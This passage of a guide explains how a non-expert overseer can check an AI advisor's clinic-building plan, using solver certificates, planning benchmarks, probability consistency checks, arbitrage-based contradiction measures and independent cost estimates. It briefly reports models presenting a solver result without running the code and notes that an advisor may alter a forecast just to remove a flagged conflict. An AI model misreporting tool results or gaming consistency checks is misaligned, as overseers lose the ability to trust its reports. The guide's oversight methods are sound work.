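| clinics ≥ 2 | 2 | 2 × clinics ≥ 4 |
| staff − 20 × clinics ≥ 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × staff − 2 × clinics ≥ 0 |
| −0.1 × staff ≥ −3.5 | 1 | −0.1 × staff ≥ −3.5 |

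The weighted constraints add up to 0 ≥ 0.5, so the cap would have to rise by at least 0.5.

If the constraints are *Ax* ≥ *b*, a certificate that they conflict is a list of weights *y* ≥ 0 for which *y*ᵀ*A* = 0 and *y*ᵀ*b* > 0. Farkas proved that one exists whenever linear constraints on real numbers have no solution. Finding the weights can take a lot of computing, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

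Requirements that involve whole numbers can conflict even when no such certificate exists. A city can't split five doctors equally between two clinics, but the equations allow 2.5 doctors each, so no choice of weights will produce a contradiction. For these problems, and for many with either/or conditions, the overseer needs a longer proof or a second solver.

### When the solver checks the wrong plan

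A solver checks only the constraints it receives. If the translation leaves out the rule about trained staff, the solver will correctly report that the clinic can open on 1 September. It will report the same if someone writes the training rule as "trained − hired ≤ 9", which allows a zero-length course. An invented requirement can make a sound plan look impossible.

A model can fail to translate a problem for a solver even when it can solve the problem without one. Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B on 77 problems of seven kinds. Its translations led to the right result on every problem of six kinds, but on none of the staff-scheduling problems, which required counting how many people worked each day and how often each person worked. With feedback on which constraints conflicted, it still got only a third of the scheduling problems right. It got all of them right when it reasoned in words and used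 no solver. Sarkar notes that a better prompt might narrow the gap.

Fixing a program so that it runs can hide mistakes in how it describes the scheduling problem. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), researchers examined 162 scheduling programs written by AI and found 104 incorrect. Of these, 89 stopped with an error message or gave unusable output. When the researchers corrected only the coding mistakes, 63 of the 104 gave the right answer. The other 41 no longer crashed, but they still described the scheduling problem wrongly.

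A constraint can also be in the written mathematics but missing from the code. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a stock-control program that lacks the rule linking each period's stock to the previous period's, so goods can appear from nowhere. Money could appear in the same way if the clinic program lacked the rule that each year opens with the previous year's closing cash.

One way to test a translation is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. At first, the versions matched for 45–67% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Repairs raised this to as much as 95% in the best arrangement, where Claude diagnosed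 GPT's errors. The hardest rules had exceptions, nested "and" and "or" conditions, or thresholds that depended on another number, all of which are very common in plans.

But if the first translation drops a requirement, the English version will lack it too, and the second translation will match the first. A second model can also share the first one's misreading. *VeriSimpl* (2026) reports rare cases in which a wrong model of a problem passed verification for this reason. In one, the model and the check were both based on a misreading of "start time" in a shift schedule.

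The overseer can catch many omissions by entering schedules she knows are bad, such as one with training that ends on 1 October and an opening on 1 September. If the program accepts such a schedule, a constraint is missing or wrong. She should also look for conditions that can never apply. A promise to rent a temporary site "if the building is late" can never take effect if another constraint fixes the handover date. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver to find such conditions, along with redundant requirements.

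The overseer should run the solver herself. In tests of legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models reported what looked like a solver's result without running the code. When the researchers ran the code, the solver gave a different result.

### How well models plan, with and without a checker

Studies from before 2025, which mostly concluded that language models could not plan reliably, are out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning tasks and checked every answer with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. But the tasks were written in a formal language, so the models didn't have to interpret prose.

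*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gave thirteen models scheduling problems written in prose and had them write the schedules without tools. GPT-5.5 did best, with valid schedules for 55.9% of 1,132 problems, while the average was 15.2%. GPT-5.5 solved all 80 of the hardest factory problems, in which jobs queue for machines. It solved only 4% of the hardest standard project-scheduling problems, which, like the clinic plan, combine dependencies with limited resources. The number of constraints the models broke also changed when the text listed the constraints in a different order.

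Even one extra requirement can make AI models much worse at planning. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added a one-sentence rule to simple planning puzzles, such as that anyone who moves the red block must move the yellow one next. This roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models, whether they wrote the plan themselves or translated the problem for a solver.

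Formal planners and checkers can help a lot. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 with a formal planner solved every task in three of four test sets and over 90% in the fourth, far more than it solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the planner. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on travel plans with budgets and other requirements. DeepSeek-V3 met every requirement in 6.7% of its plans alone, and in 57.8% when a checker reported violations and it could try again. Splitting the work by topic as well raised this to 76.7%. The researchers already had programs that tested the requirements, whereas a city would have to write its own.

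Large problems remain difficult. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested how well twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, could write programs for 180 problems from published research. The best model succeeded in 39% of cases, where success meant finding a valid answer within 1% of a commercial solver's in the same time or less.

### Which planning errors are most common

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) sorts planning errors into six categories. The benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 fields, and in its main test a model must write a complete plan before acting. The table gives the percentage of the three best models' plans that had each error, with an example of how the error might look in the clinic plan. One plan can have several errors.

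| Error | Clinic example | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | Plans six mobile vans | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Incomplete plan | Plans only four clinics | 2.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Broken constraint | Overspends the grant | 16.4 | 16.7 | 24.4 |
| Faulty logic | Fits equipment before building | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| Wrong use of a tool | Looks up wages in a property database | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
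| Made-up fact | Cites a grant that doesn't exist | 3.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

GPT-5 got 74.5% of the plans fully right, Gemini 3 Pro 71.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.1%. All three models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the scores. A language model graded the plans and may have made some mistakes.

Broken constraints were the most common error for all three, and a solver can catch them along with many ordering errors. It can't detect a made-up grant, because the grant may fit every constraint. A critic that looks for all six kinds of error can therefore catch mistakes that a solver misses. InternVL3.5-241B, an open model, got 22% of a smaller set of plans right at first. It got 43% right after general criticism from another model, and 60% when the critic used the six categories.

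Sun and colleagues also gave the models impossible tasks, which they should have refused. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with essential information missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%. A solver is even more likely to overlook missing information. It detects every contradiction among the constraints it receives, but missing information leaves it with fewer constraints, which makes a feasible schedule easier to find. Before running the solver, the overseer should ask the advisor which facts it lacked and what it assumed in their place.

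## Asking the advisor related questions

The checks so far test only what the advisor chose to put in the plan. An overseer can test more by asking the advisor new questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. For example, the finance director could ask in one session how likely all six clinics are to open on time, and in a second session how likely it is that at least one will open late. The two probabilities must add up to 1. If the advisor answers 0.8 and 0.4, she can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about builders.

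The overseer uses separate sessions because an advisor that can see its earlier answer of 0.8 can subtract it from 1 to get the chance of a delay. In a new session, it has to estimate that chance from the evidence. Each session should contain the same source documents but not the plan's own forecasts, which the advisor might copy.

### If the questions are related, so are the answers

The framework of Fluri and colleagues, which produced the World Cup example, describes such tests in general terms. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be questions and *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ) the model's answers. A consistency rule pairs a relation *P* among questions with a relation *Q* among answers, chosen so that whenever *P* holds for the questions, *Q* must hold for the true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all questions,

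*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

The overseer has to be able to check *P* and *Q* herself, but she doesn't need to know any of the true answers.

| Relation among the questions (*P*) | Relation among the answers (*Q*) | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | Equal | "How many nurses will clinic 3 need?" and "What number of nurses does clinic 3 require?" |
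| Same running total, later date | The later answer is at least as large | Total visits since launch, by the end of year 2 and by the end of year 3 |
| Opposite events | Probabilities add up to 1 | All six clinics open on time, or at least one opens late |

One set of answers that breaks the rule proves that the model is inconsistent, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it is consistent, because it might fail on a question nobody asked.

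### What the test found in chess engines

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried the method on chess, which computers had long played much better than people. A person can't tell whether an engine has judged a position correctly, but even a beginner can see that two positions are equivalent. The main engine tested, Leela Chess Zero, scores a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), with 0 meaning a draw.

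The researchers used four rules. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling, swapping the two players' positions, or playing the only legal move should not change the score. Playing the engine's recommended move should barely change it, since the score already assumes good play. The table gives the share of positions in which the scores before and after the change differed by more than each amount.

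| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Stockfish, an engine with a different design, also broke all four rules in some positions.

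When Leela used more computing to examine eight times as many possible continuations before scoring a position, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Choosing positions with a genetic algorithm instead of at random made a bigger difference to how many serious failures the researchers found. The algorithm repeatedly varies the positions with the worst contradictions to look for even worse ones. In the rotation test, 0.09% of the positions it found had a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01% for random search. Two repeat runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%. It found fewer small differences, with 8.9% of positions above 0.05 compared with 15.0% for random search.

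A second experiment also supports asking targeted questions. It tested a model that predicted whether court cases involved human rights violations. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model relied on most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. An overseer usually can't look inside the advisor to find which fact it relies on most, but she can start with the facts that most of the plan depends on, such as the grant. If two answers conflict, she should ask more questions on the same subject before moving on.

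### Rules for probabilities

Plans contain many forecasts, and probability theory supplies many rules that connect them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten of these rules. Five appear below, where F(A) is the probability the advisor gives to event A.

| Rule | Condition | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | If "all open on time" gets 0.8, "at least one opens late" must get 0.2 |
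| Consequence | If A implies B, then F(A) ≤ F(B) | "All six open on time" can't be likelier than "the first opens on time" |
| Conjunction | F(A) + F(B) − 1 ≤ F(A and B) ≤ the smaller of F(A) and F(B) | If the building is ready on time with probability 0.9 and the staff with 0.8, both are ready with probability 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | A 0.3 chance of a grant cut and a 0.5 chance of delay after a cut make a 0.15 chance of both |
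| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × F(not B) | If the clinics open on time with probability 0.5 after a cut and 0.9 without one, and a cut has probability 0.3, the overall chance is 0.15 + 0.63 = 0.78 |

The conjunction rule allows a range because events can depend on each other. If each of the six clinics has a 0.95 chance of opening on time, the chance that all six do could be anything from 0.7 to 0.95. It is about 0.74 if the delays are unrelated, and close to 0.95 if one builder's problems would hold up every clinic. An overseer who multiplied the six probabilities and rejected every other answer would flag some consistent answers as inconsistent.

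Suppose the advisor says in one session that the funder has a 0.3 chance of cutting the grant, and that a cut would delay two clinics. In another session, it gives a 0.8 chance that all six clinics will open on time. A cut implies a delay, so by the consequence rule the chance of a delay is at least 0.3. By the negation rule, the chance that all six open on time is then at most 0.7, so the advisor's 0.8 is inconsistent with its answers in the first session. The chance would be exactly 0.7 only if nothing but a grant cut could delay a clinic.

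The advisor might reply that a cut would probably, but not certainly, delay the clinics. Let *d* be the chance of a delay if the cut happens. The chance that all six open on time is then at most 1 − 0.3*d*, so the forecast of 0.8 is possible only if *d* is two-thirds or less. The finance director can ask for *d* in a third session. If the advisor answers 0.9, the limit is 0.73 and the forecasts still conflict.

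### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

Some contradictions are too small to matter. A forecaster that gives an event a 48% chance on one occasion and a 50% chance on another can still be useful, so an overseer needs to measure how bad a contradiction is. Paleka and colleagues based their measure on *arbitrage*, trading that makes a profit whatever happens.

We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose the advisor gives 0.5 to "all six clinics open on time" and 0.6 to "at least one opens late". A trader who sells one ticket of each at these prices collects 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader keeps 0.1 either way.

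If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever and make unlimited money from any contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading changes the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p* makes a profit, possibly negative, of log *p* − log *p*₀ if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't.

Let *a* be the advisor's probability for an event and *b* its probability for the opposite. The trader moves the first price to *p* and the second to 1 − *p*, so that they add up to 1. Adding the earnings from both trades gives

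- 2 log *p* − log(*a*(1 − *b*)) if the event happens
- 2 log(1 − *p*) − log((1 − *a*)*b*) if it doesn't.

Raising *p* increases the first amount and reduces the second. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest when they are equal. Solving for *p* and substituting it back gives the size of the contradiction:

V(*a*, *b*) = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

If *a* and *b* add up to 1, V is 0. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used 0.01 as their threshold for a failed check, which corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

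The measure gives more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same 0.1, but V is 0.057, more than five times as large. The measure also scores violations of different rules on one scale, so an overseer can add them up across a whole set of questions.

The formula also applies to the grant example, because a grant cut and six on-time openings can't both happen. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8, V is 0.013, just over the threshold. The trader would earn even more from the third possibility, a delay without a cut, so it doesn't reduce the guaranteed profit.

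### Consistent forecasters are not always accurate

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but an overseer would also like to know whether a consistent advisor is more likely to be right. Paleka and colleagues tested this using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. They knew the outcomes, but the events were too recent to be in the models' training data. The forecasters were eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with different prompts. For most forecasters, the researchers ran 500 sets of related questions for each rule and asked every question separately.

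The accuracy measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with smaller contradictions also tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
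| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional rule had a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. On news questions, forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate.

Part of the link exists because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten rules combined correlated only slightly more strongly. With so few forecasters, the highest correlation among the ten rules could also be partly due to luck.

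The conditional rule may be more informative because it catches a forecaster that answers 50% to everything. Such a forecaster passes the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. An overseer with time for only a few questions should therefore include some about what happens if a particular risk occurs.

### Repairing the forecasts doesn't make them better

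The trader's calculation also produces a repaired set of forecasts, which are the prices after the trade. In the grant example, the repair lowers the chance of a cut from 0.3 to about 0.25 and the chance that all six clinics open on time from 0.8 to about 0.75. These figures no longer conflict, but the repair uses no new information about the funder. If a letter from the funder supported the original 0.3, the repair has made a good forecast worse, just as reconciling accounts can replace a correct cost with a wrong one.

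Paleka and colleagues tested such repairs on GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model related questions and applied the trader's calculation to the answers to adjust the forecast, repeating the process up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules used in the repair, but they did not reliably become more consistent with other rules or more accurate.

Fluri and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of negation checks with a gap above 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of rewording checks with such a gap rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

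An overseer should hold back some of her related questions. If she tells the advisor that two of its forecasts conflict, it may change one only to make them agree. She can test the new pair against questions the advisor hasn't seen. She should also ask what evidence led it to change one figure and not the other. Developers who train a model on consistency checks face the same problem on a larger scale.

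### One conversation or several

Later research seems to disagree about whether language models still contradict themselves. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test in which models forecast real events from prediction markets. The researchers scored 21 model versions on two kinds of consistency and concluded that this ability was "largely mature" in most of them.

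The first score was the share of events for which the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as each team winning a championship, added up to 1 within a small tolerance. Every model scored between 99.3% and 99.6%. The second score measured consistency across thresholds. For example, bitcoin can't be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Scores ranged from 90.1% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

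A year later, in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B related questions in separate chats. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of opposite events must add up to 1, meeting a stricter threshold can't be more likely than meeting a looser one, and rewording a question must not change the answer. In almost every combination of model and rule, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios.

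Some of the inconsistencies were large. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region on a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

When Filbry and colleagues asked the same questions in one chat, with the earlier answers visible, the models contradicted themselves far less often. Gemini did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in only one of the 30. The models could apply the rules, but their estimates varied between separate chats.

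This explains much of the difference from Prophet Arena, where the model had to give the probabilities of all the outcomes in a single answer. The prompt also included the current market prices, and a model could do well on both measures by staying close to them. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 99.5% on each of Prophet Arena's measures, so the newer result doesn't come from testing only weaker models.

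The studies also counted failures differently.

| Study | How the model received the questions | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Separately | V of at least 0.01 | o1-mini failed 52–58% of negation checks |
| Yang and colleagues | All outcomes together, with market prices | A total outside a small tolerance, or two thresholds in the wrong order | Under 1% of totals and 0.1–9.9% of threshold pairs |
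| Filbry and colleagues | In separate chats | Any difference at all | Over 50% of scenarios for almost every model and rule |
| Filbry and colleagues | In one chat | Any difference at all | 10% of scenarios for Gemini, 1 in 30 for Gemma |

Under the strictest standard, answers of 0.50 and 0.51 to the same question count as a contradiction. Each threshold scenario had six questions, so there were 15 pairs of answers that could be in the wrong order. Filbry and colleagues' failure rates therefore measure how often the models contradicted themselves, but not by how much.

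The two questions in a pair did not always mean exactly the same thing. In one pair, one question was whether federal courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the other was whether they would "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so different answers could both be right.

### Separating contradictions from noise

Language models can give different answers to an identical question, so some contradictions between sessions are just noise. Fluri and colleagues measured this noise by asking the same question four times in the same words. It accounted for less than a fifth of the large gaps they had found between answers to reworded questions.

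Li, He and Li (2026) give a more precise comparison in *Beyond Calibration*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 test cases had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Noise alone would have produced a gap of about 0.013, so most of the inconsistency was real.

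Jev also tended to give yes too high a probability. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. A finance director could see the same pattern if she asked separately whether the clinics will open on time, up to six months late, or later than that. Asking for all three probabilities in one question would give her better figures, but she couldn't use them to discover the bias.

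However, asking questions together doesn't always make the answers consistent. When Li and colleagues shuffled all ten questions about a case, hid how they were related, and sent them to Jev in one request, the average gap stayed at 0.064. A shared chat did help Filbry and colleagues' models, perhaps because, unlike Jev, they could read their earlier answers before giving the next one.

How consistent a model appears also depends on how researchers measure its probabilities. Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B the same questions and measured its probabilities in two ways. When they used the likelihood that its first word would be "yes" or "no", the average gap was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down a probability, the gap fell to 0.122, and the errors tended towards accepting both. An overseer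 should therefore ask every question in the same format, or she may mistake a difference between formats for a contradiction in the advisor's forecasts.

### Questions for the clinic plan

The finance director can use both kinds of test. Asking related questions in one session tests whether the advisor can give forecasts that fit together, which is the least a written plan should do. Asking them in separate sessions tests whether it gives similar forecasts when it can't see its earlier answers. Suppose the plan gives a 0.8 chance that all six clinics open on time, but in a new session the advisor gives a 0.4 chance that at least one opens late. The second answer implies a 0.6 chance that all six open on time, so the advisor could easily have put 0.6 in the plan. If a spending decision depends on the difference, she shouldn't commit the money until she has outside evidence, such as the builder's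 record on earlier projects.

A small set of questions would cover the main risks:

- the chance that all six clinics open on time, and the chance that at least one does not
- the chance that at least four, five and six clinics are open by the end of year 3
- the chance of a grant cut, the chance of a delay if it happens, and the chance of both.

The overseer should ask each question at least twice to see how much the answers vary by chance, and have a colleague confirm that the questions are related in the way she thinks. Paleka and colleagues used a language model for the second check, rejecting pairs in which, for example, one question was not the opposite of the other.

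Each question should also state what the city will do, because forecasts can change the events they describe. Fluri and colleagues' framework doesn't handle this problem. If the advisor warns that the third clinic will probably open late, the council may hire a second builder, and the clinic may then open on time. The advisor might assume in one session that the council acts on the warning and in another that it does nothing, so its forecasts could differ without either being wrong. Adding "if the council approves the plan as written and hires no extra builder" to every question removes this source of false alarms.

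These questions can't expose a mistake that the advisor makes in every session, such as assuming the wrong wage. To catch that, the finance director needs outside evidence or an estimate from someone who doesn't share the advisor's belief.

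## Comparing independent estimates

To find out that the wage of 0.10 is wrong, the finance director needs an estimate made without using the advisor's figure. She can get one in several ways, but each tends to repeat certain errors.

| Second figure | Clinic example | Errors it may repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | Ask for year 3 running costs in ten new sessions | Anything the model gets wrong every time |
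| A different model | Give another company's model the same documents | Errors in the documents, and mistakes both models learned |
| A top-down estimate | Multiply visits by the cost per visit at existing clinics | A wrong number of visits |
| Past projects | Look up what the city's last few clinics cost to build | Price changes since then |

The plan's running costs for year 3 are a *bottom-up* estimate, which adds the parts, 12 million for pay and 2 million for equipment, to get 14 million. A *top-down* estimate starts from a figure for the whole. Suppose the city's existing clinics spend 270 per visit, of which 240 is pay. At that rate, 60,000 visits would cost 16.2 million.

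| Year 3 running costs | Plan | At existing clinics' rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | 12 | 14.4 | +2.4 |
| Equipment | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | 14 | 16.2 | +2.2 |

Pay accounts for the gap. If the existing clinics have as many staff per visit as the plan does, they must be paying each staff member 0.12. The finance director should check the pay scale before correcting the plan, because the existing clinics may employ more senior nurses. She shouldn't average the two totals, because the result, 15.1, would be wrong whichever wage is right.

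### The independent cost estimate

The US government has a standard procedure for this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, describes it in GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). The guide divides cost estimating into twelve steps. In the seventh, the office running a programme adds up its own estimate and compares the total with an *independent cost estimate* from a group outside that office. The comparison has four parts, according to GAO's *Pulling the Point Estimate Together and Comparing to an Independent Cost Estimate*:

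1. Both teams start from the same technical description of the project and the same ground rules.
2. The outside team makes its estimate with different methods and, where possible, different data.
3. The teams reconcile the two estimates. They confirm that they costed the same project under the same assumptions, and look for the causes of any remaining gap.
4. They write down and justify the differences, and present them to the managers who will decide.

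GAO's basic test of independence is whether the programme office can influence the estimator. An estimator whom the office hires, or who shares a boss with it, may be too optimistic. In the clinic case, neither the health department, which wants the clinics, nor the advisor should choose the second estimator.

According to GAO, estimates tend to rise the further the estimator is from the programme office. In US defence programmes, independent estimates have usually been higher than the programmes' own and closer to the final cost. But managers sometimes ignore an independent estimate because it is too high.

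The first and third parts are easy to neglect. When the US Coast Guard and Navy planned new polar icebreakers, one naval office made the programme's estimate and another made the independent one. The designers then changed the ship, including the weight of its propulsion system, but the programme was moving so fast that nobody reconciled the estimates again. The two estimates were now for different ships, so comparing them was a weaker check on whether either was right.

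However, any error in a shared description affects both estimates. The top-down figure of 16.2 million uses the plan's 60,000 visits. If only 7,000 people a year come to each clinic, both estimates are for the wrong amount of work and could still agree. The finance director therefore needs a separate estimate of visits, perhaps from attendance at the existing clinics.

The overseer should also ask which figures the second team estimated itself. GAO notes that some reviews re-estimate only the expensive or risky items and copy the rest from the programme office. A copied figure always matches the original, so the match is no evidence that the figure is right.

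### How much several estimates are worth

Two people who look up the wage on the same outdated pay scale will agree, and both will be wrong. The Bayes formula for a passed check applies here if *q* is the chance that the second estimator makes the same mistake as the first, instead of the chance that a faulty plan passes. Suppose the finance director is 60% confident in the wage, and a second estimator always agrees when the wage is right. Agreement raises her confidence to 94% if *q* is 0.1, but only to 68% if *q* is 0.7.

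For numerical estimates, a simple formula measures the overlap. Suppose *n* estimates have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²) / *n*² = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as precise:

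*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five estimates with *r* = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so no number of estimates with *r* = 0.6 can be worth more than 1.7.

| Estimates | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
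| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

In *Why Are Experts Correlated* (2009), Broomell and Budescu credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which remarks on how low such limits tend to be.

The formula assumes that the estimates are equally precise, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the errors average out to zero. The last assumption matters most for a plan. If every estimator uses an old pay scale, the average will be too low no matter how many estimators there are, and the formula will overstate the value of their estimates.

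The *r* in the formula is also the correlation between errors, not between answers. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen *Time* magazine staff who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, but good forecasts correlate anyway because they are all close to the truth. To measure *r*, an overseer needs questions with known answers, such as how much finished projects cost.

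When two estimates have correlated errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, but their disagreement is stronger evidence of a problem. Suppose the bottom-up and top-down estimates of running costs each have a standard error of 1 million. If their errors are independent, a gap of 2.2 million or more will arise by chance about one time in eight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance falls to about one in seventy, because estimates with correlated errors tend to be closer together.

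### Asking several models

A city could ask nine AI models for an estimate instead of one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the extra models add. Nine models from seven developers each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

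The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by voting, even allowing for differences in question difficulty. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though finding out which model is best requires knowing the right answers.

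These were short classification questions, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But other tasks show similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

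Forecasts are closer to what a plan contains. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. The typical correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may come from the events themselves, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

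It is less clear whether using models from different companies helps. In Kohli's test, models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops and found a bigger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 combinations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but together they beat any one of them alone. An overseer who wants a second AI opinion should therefore choose another company's model over a new prompt for the same one, without assuming that its errors will be independent.

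### Asking one model many times

An even easier check is to run the same model again and see whether it repeats its answer. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. The questions came from a graduate-level science test and a mathematics competition, and each student asked each assigned question 50 times. Ding then examined whether the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the answers matched it.

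The link between agreement and accuracy was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but weak, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. At least 80% of its answers matched on 77% of its science results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 28% of such cases when prompted to reason step by step.

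Some of the agreement had little to do with the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that it chose answers partly by their position in the list, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. A few of the official answers may also have been wrong, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

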